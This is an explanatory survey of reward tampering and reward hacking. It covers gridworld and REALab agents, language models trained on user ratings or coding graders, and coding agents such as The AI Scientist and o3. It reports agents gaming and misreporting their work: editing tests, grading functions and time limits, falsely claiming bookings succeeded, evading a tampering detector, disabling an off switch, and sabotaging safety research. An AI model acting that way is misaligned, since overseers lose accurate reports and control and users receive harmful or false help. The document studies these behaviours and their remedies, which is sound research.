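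*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) cites earlier research in which people tended to follow recommendations closely even when the recommendations were random. This supports the assumption that people often do what a recommender suggests, but it does not establish that their opinions change as a result. The paper models that change in opinion but does not measure it.

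The objection rules out using these simulations as evidence that real recommenders steer people. It is much weaker against the main finding of Krueger and colleagues, who compared two training methods on the same artificial users. The rules allowed users to be moved in both cases, and selection led programs to move them further. The comparison shows what a training method can do if users can be moved, and the search experiment shows that real users can be, at least in what they click on.

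For real platforms, evidence is still missing that influencing users improves the score a company actually uses, and that the company's way of choosing between programs responds to that improvement. A platform could test this by giving a random group of users a recommender that never updates, and everyone else the normal one. After a year, researchers could train the same new prediction program separately on each group. If the normal recommender had been steering people towards predictability, its users should be easier for the new program to predict, even though that program had never recommended anything to them. The researchers would also have to count the users who had left each group, because most of the improvement in the video service example came from users leaving.

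## Gridworld agents that alter their own reward signal

An agent that tampers with its reward signal makes its score inaccurate, whereas a recommender that steers its users does make fewer errors, as its score shows. Researchers have studied tampering in *gridworlds*, small simulated worlds made of squares, and in similar 3D worlds. The designer puts the reward calculation inside the world, where the agent can reach it, and keeps a second score that the agent never sees. If the agent's own score rises and the hidden one doesn't, the agent's score is no longer accurate.

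### Rocks and diamonds

In a gridworld that Everitt and colleagues call rocks and diamonds, an agent can push objects into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks. At each step the agent receives

reward = *D* × (diamonds in the goal area) + *K* × (rocks in the goal area)

where *D* starts at 1 and *K* at −1. The two numbers are part of the world too. Each has its own square, and it flips between −1 and 1 when the agent stands there. These rewards per step follow from the rule:

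| In the goal area | Reward by the original rule | Reward after the agent flips *K* to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One diamond | 1 | 1 |
| One diamond and one rock | 0 | 2 |
| One rock | −1 | 1 |

An agent that flips *K* and then pushes in both objects receives a reward of 2 per step instead of 1, but the result is worth 0 to the user.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, trained agents in a gridworld with more rocks than diamonds, where the agent can change the reward by pushing a word around the grid. A standard reinforcement learning agent quickly learned to earn more by moving the word and collecting rocks. A second agent, which judged its plans by the reward rule in force when it made them, left the word alone. The standard agent earned more measured reward, but the second was much better at collecting diamonds.

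### Two routes to reward

Everitt and colleagues explain the difference with causal diagrams, in which each arrow means that one thing affects another. This is a cut-down version:

```
Standard agent
  action now  →  objects later      →  reward
  action now  →  reward rule later  →  reward

Agent that uses its current reward rule
  action now       →  objects later  →  reward
  reward rule now  →  reward
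```

A standard agent's actions can affect its reward through the rocks and diamonds, as the user intended, or by changing the reward rule. This second possibility gives the agent an incentive to tamper with the rule.

The other agent imagines the results of each plan and scores them with the rule it has now. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-reward-function optimization*. A more generous current rule would raise the agent's score, but that rule was set before the agent acted, so no action can change it. If the agent imagines flipping *K* and pushing in a rock, it still counts the rock as −1. To do this, it must be able to look up the reward for a situation it has only imagined. That should often be possible, because the reward function is usually a computer program.

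The agent in the experiment used a simpler method. It learned one estimate of future rocks and another of future diamonds, and maximized whichever one the current rule specified. This removes the incentive to tamper with the rule, but the agent could still push the word by accident and start collecting rocks.

The same idea applies to advice from people. In a worked example from Everitt and colleagues, an expert has told the agent that the user wants diamonds. The agent has two actions left and receives a reward of 1 each time it gathers what the latest advice recommends. Gathering a rock always works, but gathering a diamond works only 25% of the time. The agent can also consult a fool, who always recommends rocks. Trying for a diamond twice has an expected reward of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while consulting the fool and then gathering a rock has a reward of 0 + 1 = 1. A standard agent therefore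 consults the fool. An agent that judges both plans by the expert's advice gives the rock a value of 0, so it tries for diamonds.

### Should the agent protect its reward rule?

An agent that plans with its current reward rule may have a different rule later, and designers have to decide whether it should plan for such changes. If it does, it has a reason to keep its current rule, because with a different one it would stop collecting diamonds. It would then guard against accidental changes to the rule, but it might also stop the user from correcting a mistake in it.

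The alternative is an agent that plans as if its current reward rule will always apply. It has no reason to resist correction or to make it easy. Everitt and colleagues imagine such an agent starting a diamond-making process that nobody can stop. Even if the agent knows that the user will want only a million diamonds and will then change the rule, it starts the process because the current rule rewards every diamond.

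The choice of learning algorithm may unintentionally determine whether an agent takes later changes into account. Everitt and colleagues suggest that algorithms that learn the value of their own actual behaviour tend to do so, while Q-learning tends to ignore such changes. DeepMind (2017) had earlier tested two agents in a gridworld with an off switch and a button that disabled it. A2C, which learns from its own current behaviour, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, a form of Q-learning, went straight to the goal. These results fit the suggestion, but two agents are too few to establish a general rule. Pressing the button is a constraint change because it removes a limit on the agent without changing the reward.

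### Feedback made of movable blocks

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task mathematically as a *Markov decision process*, which consists mainly of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function. This description excludes tampering because the agent always receives exactly what the reward function returns. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) calls this the secure feedback assumption. It is reasonable for a chess program, whose moves can't affect the code that records a win, but it can fail for a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings, because the assistant can influence the user.

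Their alternative, the *Corrupt Feedback MDP*, separates the reward that defines the task from the feedback that trains the agent. At each step the agent takes an action and may also send a query, such as a question about a possible action. The designer's feedback function produces a true answer, but the agent receives

observed feedback = *c*(next state, query, true feedback)

where *c* is the *corruption function*. If *c* always returns the true feedback, the problem is secure again. Because *c* depends on the next state, which the agent's action affects, the agent may be able to change what it observes.

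REALab studies this problem in a 3D world where agents collect apples. It stores feedback in *registers*, pairs of blocks whose distance apart represents a number. The agent can push or carry the blocks like any other object. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading, so tampering is more rewarding here when its effect persists.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained agents in a REALab task where small apples were worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

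| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The standard agent went straight to the registers, carried them off and ignored the apples. The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from disturbing the registers, so its 6% rate serves as a baseline. These figures are averages over two training runs, and the standard agent's tampering rate differed by about 20 percentage points between the two.

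The most worrying result is that an agent learned to evade a tampering detector. Uesato and colleagues trained the detector, penalized the agent when it fired, and ended the episode when the estimated probability of tampering exceeded 50%. The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent trained without it. An agent trained with it learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

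### Approval for actions the agent did not take

The approval agents receive feedback that rates how good an action is overall, including its later consequences, so they can choose the best-rated action at each step without planning ahead. Not planning ahead was enough on its own to reduce tampering. These agents collected apples as intended until their route took them close to a register, which they then picked up. An agent that looks only one step ahead won't detour to tamper, but it will still tamper when it can do so immediately.

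*Decoupled approval* removes most of the remaining incentive. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out the first, asks for approval of the second, and learns only from that answer.

Suppose an agent chooses between collecting an apple, with a true approval of 1, and moving a register, with a true approval of 0. Moving the register adds 10 to whatever number arrives next. The agent currently picks each action half the time.

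| Average feedback about | Apple | Register |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled approval | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

With ordinary approval, the agent gets the extra 10 only when it has moved the register, so moving it looks like the better action. With decoupled approval, the agent moves the register in half of all steps, whichever action it asks about. The average approval for each action therefore rises by 5, and the apple's average stays 1 higher than the register's.

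Uesato and colleagues prove that this works in general when the corruption adds the same amount to the answer to every query. For *policy gradient* methods, which adjust the probability of each action directly, that amount cancels out of the average update. The researchers consider the assumption that the amount is always the same too strong for many real settings. If moving the register added 10 only to answers about moving registers, the averages in the example would be 1 for the apple and 5 for the register, and the agent would learn to tamper.

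The method also needs accurate approval, which in the experiments came from a network that had already learned the task from secure rewards. A person in its place would have to rate actions the agents had not carried out, and do so often, since training took roughly 100 million steps.

### Checking an experience before learning from it

Most reinforcement learning agents have no reward function that they can consult about imagined situations. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, adapted the idea of using current values to ordinary learning algorithms. Their agent learns its own model of the reward, and when the reward it receives differs from the model's prediction, it runs a check:

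1. It makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without.
2. It simulates how each copy would behave.
3. It scores both with its present estimates of reward.
4. It learns from the experience only if the first copy scores at least as well as the second.

One version of rocks and diamonds has a switch that changes the measured reward for a rock from −1 to 10 per step. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, the agent then receives 11, although the true reward is still 0. A copy of the agent trained on this experience goes after rocks. The agent scores the copy using its current estimates, which still give rocks a negative value, so the copy scores badly and the agent discards the experience.

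The copies must be trained for many steps. Opryshko and colleagues also tried comparing the agent before and after a single update, but this didn't reliably prevent exploitation. The agent's behaviour changes only once its estimates have started to favour the exploit, and by then a comparison based on those estimates favours the change too.

The experiments covered four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of the method in each. Ordinary learners exploited the faulty rewards, while agents with the check performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. On the robot tasks, the check made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

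However, a simpler method did nearly as well. When Opryshko and colleagues removed the check and stopped updating the reward model after initial training, the agent matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, including rocks and diamonds. The check clearly helped in Absent Supervisor, a gridworld where the agent receives the penalty for a shortcut only when a supervisor is present. In that task, nine out of ten runs with the frozen reward model did worse than the worst run with the true reward.

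Both methods depend on what the agent learned first. In the gridworlds, the agent first trained in a version without the exploit. In a box-moving world, the check made no difference without this initial training, but 300 steps of it were enough in every run. If the initial training already rewards the wrong behavior, as in CoastRunners, that behavior will pass the check.

Current values also help little if the agent corrupts the information they apply to. In a gridworld called Tomato Watering, an agent should water tomatoes as they dry out, but stepping on a bucket makes everything look like a watered tomato. The check worked there only because Opryshko and colleagues gave it a simulation that the bucket couldn't affect. Everitt and colleagues analyse a remedy that Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, which bases reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on what it currently sees.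 An agent that knows it is standing on the bucket could then still believe that the tomatoes are dry.

### Language models in the same grids

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned nine safety gridworlds into text and tested four 2025 language models on them without further training. The prompts gave the grid and the possible moves but no goal. Tomato Watering is the clearest case of tampering among the nine. Its hidden score counts only tomatoes that are really watered.

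| Model | Observed score | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

Three of the models scored higher by the corrupted measure than by the true one. This is weak evidence that they were trying to raise their scores, because none reached a quarter of the observed maximum, and a model that doesn't know its goal may step on the bucket by accident. A model can also look safe by accident. In the off-switch world, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a high hidden score by walking onto the square that shut it down, which it had mistaken for an object to pick up.

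When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct what to do in Boat Race, where the agent should complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. This 31-point gain suggests that the missing goal explains a good deal of that model's failure. Çağatan and Zhao argue that it is not the main problem, and the Thinking version scored 48 without being told what to do. All four models had lower observed scores than hidden ones in Boat Race, so their failures were mostly poor play, although GPT-5-mini sometimes stepped back and forth on one square to collect its reward.

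Training experiments give stronger evidence. Çağatan and Zhao used reinforcement learning on smaller models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, these models scored close to the minimum and showed no gap between observed and hidden scores. In Boat Race, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth on one square. Their observed score rose to about 22 while the hidden score ended near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model reached about 40 on the observed score and 25 on the hidden one. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the exploit.

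Both of these worlds involve exploiting a badly designed reward, and Çağatan and Zhao did not train any model on Tomato Watering. Their results therefore show that training can widen the gap between observed and intended reward, but they do not show that it teaches these models to tamper.

### Three conditions for tampering

Three conditions seem to matter in these experiments. First, the agent must be able to reach the feedback process. In REALab, tampering fell from 78% to 6% of episodes when the rewards were secure, even though the agent could still move the blocks.

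Second, the agent has to find the opportunity through exploration. In one of Opryshko and colleagues' tasks, a robot arm should reach for a target, but it also earns a bonus of 50 if its tip stays within a small region for 15 steps in a row. Random movements hardly ever achieve this, and the ordinary learner typically discovered the bonus only when a target happened to lie inside the region.

Third, the agent must value reward as measured after it has acted. The agent that instead judged plans by its current rule left the word alone. This condition requires little foresight, since the approval agents looked only one step ahead and still picked up nearby registers.

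In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the first condition makes the incentive present, the second affects whether the agent pursues it, and the third allows the learning algorithm to reveal it. Kumar and colleagues expect more capable agents to find tampering easier and to recognise its value more readily. How much an agent can do in one action also matters. An agent that moves one square at a time may need a long and unlikely sequence of moves to reach its reward calculation, while one that gives instructions to other software might need only one command.

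### Do worlds with a tampering square prove anything?

It is fair to object that these agents tampered because the designers built a way to do it and put it within reach. The 78% in REALab can't be used to estimate how often agents tamper elsewhere, because it would change if the designers moved the registers further from the apples or made the large apple worth 1,000.

The comparisons are more informative because the agents faced the same world and differed in how they learned. A toy world can also refute a general claim with one example. In the REALab experiment, a detector that caught every known case of tampering was not enough to train a safe agent, even in a room with some apples and a few blocks.

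Kumar and colleagues describe REALab as a unit test, a small check that a design should pass before anyone relies on it. A method that fails in a toy world has a real fault, but one that passes may depend on something the toy world supplied, such as the perfectly informed supervisor used with decoupled approval or the trustworthy simulation in the tomato world.

Çağatan and Zhao say that researchers still have to show whether their results carry over to agents that write code or use other software. Researchers could test this by giving the same agents a gridworld and a realistic task with the same flaw. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) pairs five gridworlds with written scenarios in this way, including a database migration and a compliance review. Tomato Watering is not one of the five, but a coding task in which the agent could edit its own test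 report would be a close equivalent.

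## Language models trained by graders they can influence

Language models can reach their reward signal through what they write, rather than by moving to it as the gridworld agents did. Their reward comes from a *grader*, which may be a person, another model or a program that runs tests. If an answer can raise its score by affecting the grader, training may teach the model to influence the grader instead of doing the task.

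### From flattery to an editable reward

*Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), an early test by the AI company Anthropic, describes a model trained on a sequence of tasks, each allowing more serious cheating than the last. At first the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. Later it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. Finally, the researchers gave it a version of its own training code, where it could edit how its reward was calculated. They never trained it in this last setting, so any tampering there had to come from what it had learned earlier.

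The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and hid the edit in seven of them. A comparison model, trained only to be helpful, made no attempt in 100,000 trials. It would have tampered about 137 times at the first model's rate, so chance cannot explain the difference.

The researchers then trained the model not to flatter users. This greatly reduced tampering but did not end it. Adding general training in harmlessness made no significant difference.

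The setting was artificial because the researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training and gave it a private space for reasoning. They measured how cheating spreads, and their summary does not report whether the model became better or worse at its tasks.

### When the grader is a user

Many companies collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from chatbot users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on similar ratings from other language models that simulated users. They repeatedly collected rated conversations and adjusted the model towards highly rated replies.

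As a language model was trained on user ratings, its ratings rose while its help got worse. In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the users could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of travelling. In another setting, users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, and the model learned to provide it.

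Misleading a user into rating a failed booking highly is a form of tampering, because human feedback is part of how success is measured. In a third setting, which was closer to steering, the model learned to nudge users into deciding to try something harmful, because those who did had a good experience at first and gave better ratings afterwards.

Most people would probably not reward harmful advice, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy conversations with only a small share of users who would. Even when that share was 2%, the model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It did not need to be told that a user was gullible. Some invented ratings show why training favours this:

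| The model's behaviour | Rating from the 98% | Rating from the 2% | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.788 |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.214 |
| Harmful encouragement for the 2% only | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.802 |

Targeting vulnerable users raises the average rating by less than 2%, so a company watching overall satisfaction would hardly notice. But the rating more than quadruples in conversations with those users, and the algorithm learns from individual conversations.

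Standard tests for flattery and toxic language missed the problem too, with the trained model scoring the same as the original when 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding safety examples had little effect on the harmful advice, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the false claims, but the model learned to discourage travel instead, much as the REALab agent learned to tamper in ways its detector missed.

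The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would do the same. It shows what this kind of training can do if a few people reward such behaviour.

### What spreads from coding shortcuts

Flattery works less well on automated tests than on human graders, but a model that writes code may be able to interfere with the tests. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what happens when models learn to do this. They told models about possible shortcuts, either in the instructions or through extra training documents, and then trained them on real coding environments where the shortcuts worked. The models learned to use the shortcuts. They also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share their trainers' aims, although nobody had trained them to do so. Researchers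 call this spread from one narrow bad habit to broader bad behavior *emergent misalignment*.

When the training instructions described shortcuts as acceptable, the models still used them, but the other misbehaviour mostly did not appear. This method is called *inoculation prompting*. The usual explanation is that a model taking a permitted shortcut is not disobeying anyone, so rewarding the shortcut does not also reward disobedience.

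In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with an openly available model and 103 coding problems. The model's misalignment score rose as its use of shortcuts approached 100%. Adding the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" to the instructions kept the score close to that of models that had never learned the shortcuts.

They then tried to teach the model the same idea in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented shortcuts as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of shortcuts and defended them in debates. But after it learned to use them, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The model's stated opinion of shortcuts was therefore a poor predictor of how learning them would affect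 it.

Golechha, Black and Bloom got less consistent results at the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four open models with instructions that described the shortcuts and told the models not to use them. All four learned the shortcuts anyway under most training settings, but the effect on other behaviour was uneven. In a variant that taught the shortcuts through documents, one model framed an innocent colleague in 65% of trials but misbehaved in only 2.5% to 5.5% on three other tests. According to Jose and Stastny, the team also found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Models seem to learn shortcuts readily, but how far misbehaviour spreads, and whether new instructions limit it, depends on the model and the training.

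When Golechha and colleagues penalised a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, it still learned the shortcuts. But its written reasoning described solving the problem properly, so anyone relying on that reasoning to catch cheating would have missed it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a larger experiment, in which the company trained a model on 80 of its own environments that it knew were exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. The same model did not go as far before this training, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. The public models had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so the flawed environments are a more likely cause than reinforcement learning in general.

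These studies provide much less evidence about coding skill. Jose and Stastny could not have measured it, because they had deliberately made the tests fail correct programs. Golechha and colleagues chose problems that a strong model solved only about 5% of the time, after finding that harder problems led models to take shortcuts more consistently.

### Does the model follow the task or the grader?

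A model might learn one shortcut as a habit, or it might learn more generally to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test for the second possibility in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They made two copies of a model and trained the first on invented documents in which graders favour a certain coding style and the developer prefers the alternative. They trained the second on documents in which these preferences are reversed. The *grader gap* is how much more often the first copy uses the style than the second. It is large and positive if the model follows the grader's preference over the developer's.

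They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and the developer, stayed comparatively flat. Compared with an early version, a late version's choice to keep or break a promise not to use a forbidden tool depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

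The measure also detected known cheating. In an open model trained to use shortcuts, the gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. A larger gap doesn't mean the model has become better or worse at coding, because either style can produce a working program. A model could improve at its task throughout training and still become more dependent on its grader's preferences.

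### Shortcuts alongside real improvement

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four deliberately flawed environments from 2026:

- Harmful requests came in different writing styles during tests and ordinary use, and models learned to behave safely only in the style of the tests.
- Models marked their own answers, with occasional audits. When audits were rare, they learned to claim success whatever the truth.
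- Models wrote summaries for a score based on matching words. The more capable ones produced summaries that scored well but were less useful to a reader.
- Models submitted code in a form that also contained an editable score field, and learned to change the score instead of solving the problem.

In the second environment, a small change in the rules can reverse the incentive. Suppose a claim of success earns 1 point, an admission of failure earns 0, and a false claim exposed by an audit loses 4. If *q* is the chance of an audit, a false claim earns (1 − *q*) − 4*q* points on average, which is more than admitting failure earns when *q* is less than 1/5.

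No one told the models to cheat. In the self-marking and writing-style environments, they found the exploit by chance, received a reward and repeated it. The word-matching score rewarded cheating from the start. Models that had learned one exploit found others faster, and models trained on those models' answers also cheated more.

Only the fourth environment involved changing the score directly, and the models left the problem there unsolved. But IBM Research says that, across the experiments, shortcuts often appeared alongside real gains in task performance. A developer who saw the gains could easily miss the cheating.

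### When shortcuts crowd out the skill

Other experiments from 2026 found that shortcuts replaced honest work, especially when honest work rarely succeeded. The way GRPO, a common learning algorithm, weights attempts helps explain this. Like the algorithm in Wang's household tasks, it calculates each attempt's influence on training by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

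Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem. One uses a shortcut that earns the same reward as a correct solution, while failed attempts earn nothing.

| Correct solutions among the other 15 attempts | Influence of the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.87 |
| 3 | 1.73 |
| 8 | 0.88 |
| 15 | 0 |

The shortcut has the most influence when nothing else works. As correct solutions become common, it loses influence and has to compete with them.

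Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed this competition between solving problems and rewriting tests in two small models that could change the tests for their own programs. For about the first 10 training steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their programs could not pass even the new versions. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems. Few of these attempts succeeded, and from about step 25 the models went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that their programs always passed.

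Wu and Tang gave the models easier problems to test whether scarce honest reward was responsible. The stronger model solved them honestly throughout, but the weaker one still went back to rewriting the tests. They also limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to rewriting the tests.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle to track real and measured success separately. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can also edit the puzzle or the program that checks the answer. Of eight models trained directly on the puzzle, six got better at it and two learned to cheat, so models that can exploit a flawed reward don't always learn to do so.

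Earlier training can change whether a model learns to cheat. Before reinforcement learning, the team trained models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, keeping only those that passed the tests. Fewer than 200 of these, about 1.2%, had passed by cheating. After reinforcement learning, one model that had previously improved honestly cheated on more than 96% of puzzles in the final evaluation, while another of similar size hardly cheated at all. Where cheating spread, real success levelled off or fell, and some models stopped giving correct solutions they had been able to find.

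The examples also affected how a model cheated. The model that cheated on 96% of puzzles nearly always altered the checking program, while one that had learned to cheat without the examples changed the target to a number it could reach. Changing the target rewrites the goal condition in Kirsh's task graph, which none of his animals did.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) found that tasks can also be too easy. The company trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write short texts following stated rules, and secretly added reward for using the word "silver". It then changed how hard the rules were to satisfy.

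| Task | Score on the stated rules | Steps until half the texts used "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfy every rule at once | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Satisfy only the easiest rule | Perfect from the start | 47 |
| Satisfy any one rule | Perfect from the start | 51 |
| Satisfy as many of the nine rules as possible | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Satisfy as many of seven rules as possible | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

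"Silver" spread most slowly where the model could still improve at the stated task. Prime Intellect gives one figure for each setting, so chance may account for the smaller differences. Easy tasks did not protect against "silver" because it earned extra reward even for a perfect text. They do protect against shortcuts like the one in the GRPO example, which only matched the reward for a correct solution and so had no influence once every attempt succeeded.

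Rare shortcuts spread slowly, but they could still become common. In a related test, Prime Intellect rewarded a word that appeared in 0.16% of the model's stories before training. After 100 training steps, the word appeared in nearly half of the stories.

### Delaying shortcuts without losing the skill

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict when shortcuts would take over, using 325 training runs on coding problems. They defined the takeover as the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts used a shortcut. The initial rate of shortcuts was not enough to predict the takeover, and some models that started with a higher rate took longer to get there. Prime Intellect's rare words did spread more slowly, but that comparison kept the model and training method the same.

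Shortcuts could take over sooner when the model made more attempts at each problem. If 1% of attempts use a shortcut, a set of 16 contains at least one about 15% of the time, and a set of 64 about 47% of the time. Shortcuts also took over sooner when the model was given easy problems first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, when few correct solutions compete with a shortcut the model has already found.

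Researchers built a simulator from a few training runs and used it to choose better orders in which to present the same problems. In real training, shortcuts became dominant 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders. The share of honest, correct solutions before that point was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Reordering gave the model longer to learn before shortcuts dominated, at which point a developer could stop training, but it did not remove the flaw in the tests.

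Khalifa and colleagues compared remedies on the model that had learned to cheat on nearly every puzzle. Each remedy brought its cheating below 20%, but their effects on real success differed. A strict instruction not to interfere with the tests reduced real success to zero, while a milder version left it at about 40%. Inoculation prompting lowered real success at first, though it partly recovered. Penalties for detected cheating let real success recover and keep rising. Removing the cheating examples before training produced the highest real success, about 78%.

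Warnings can even have the opposite effect. Prime Intellect told its small model not to write about metals, without mentioning "silver", and its use of the word began rising sharply at step 41 instead of step 64. The company suggests that naming the subject made related words more likely, and that a model this small did not process "do not" reliably.

Another approach is to restrict the training updates. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that the direction of the updates changes much more in runs where a model learns to cheat than in clean ones. Keeping updates within directions taken from a clean run delayed shortcuts on math problems and preserved more of the model's performance.

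Developers can also repair the environments, but this is hard when they are producing new ones quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after the model began addressing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems that included exploitable rewards and broken tasks. Human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic has since written that monitoring and reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

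## Coding agents that edit tests and time limits

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run programs, so it can often change the tests that check its work or the code that limits its running time. *The AI Scientist* (2024) presents an early example, a system that the company Sakana AI and two universities built to do machine learning research from idea to finished paper. For each idea, the system edited an experiment's code, ran it and wrote up the results. Each run had a two-hour limit. When experiments took too long, the system sometimes edited the limit instead of making its code faster, in one case raising it to four hours. Dharna and colleagues, who include some of the system's developers, also describe a run in which the system made its script relaunch itself repeatedly until it crashed.

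Raising the time limit resembles cheating because the developers meant the limit to hold, though the system may have had no way to know that. The instructions that Sakana AI released with the system do not mention the limit, and the line it edited appears to belong to the experiment file that the developers had told it to change. Dharna and colleagues describe a controlled sandbox (a closed-off area for running code), while the original paper, as quoted in *danger ai scientist danger*, reports "minimal direct sandboxing". The published accounts don't say whether the system could have made its code fast enough, so the incident is not evidence that it changed the limit for lack of skill.

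Programs found similar shortcuts before language models could write code. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes, describes GenProg, which repairs faulty software by artificial evolution. It varies the code, tests the variants and breeds from those that pass the most tests. In one experiment, variants scored better the closer their output came to the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many variants that were still faulty suddenly had perfect scores. One variant had deleted the files, and the scoring program gave full marks when it found nothing to compare. Because the files stayed deleted, this single deletion gave the variant's competitors full marks too, so it gained no advantage over them.

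GenProg also found shortcuts that didn't involve changing the files. When researchers tried it on a faulty sorting program, it made the program always return an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. In another project, which limited processor time, it produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

### What each shortcut changes

Deleting the files was tampering, because it disabled the comparison that measured success. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to search for useful programs, did something similar. One of its developers told Dharna and colleagues that it found where the correct answer was stored in memory and changed it to make it easier to reach. The empty list and the sleeping programs instead exploited a loose test and a loosely worded time limit, without changing anything outside the program being tested.

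*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, describes two examples from OpenAI's o3. In a programming contest task, o3 tampered with the grading by replacing the function that scored solutions with one that always returned a perfect score. In another task, which asked for fast code for a graphics processor, o3's code found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed and returned it. The code also disabled a step that the timer needed to measure the work. Disabling that step was tampering, but copying the answer was not, because it altered nothing. A single solution can therefore combine tampering with a shortcut that leaves the test unchanged.

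NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term *solution contamination* for cases where an agent solves a test by finding information it wasn't supposed to have. The agent has neither improved its skill nor reshaped its environment.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, found four methods that agents used to pass tests dishonestly. Some edited the tests. The other three methods stay within the agent's own code:

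- recognising a particular test and returning the output it expects;
- counting how often the test has called a function, so as to answer the same question differently the second time;
- returning an object that reports itself equal to whatever the test compares it with.

The last of these is a borderline case, since it leaves the test file intact but makes the comparison meaningless.

The distinction matters for anyone trying to catch a shortcut, because undoing a change to the surroundings exposes only some of them.

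| Kind of shortcut | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint change | Raising a time limit from two hours to four | Restoring the limit and running the program again |
| Tampering | Editing a test, or replacing the grading function | Running the original tests |
| Shortcut within the answer | Returning a stored output for each known test | Running new tests |

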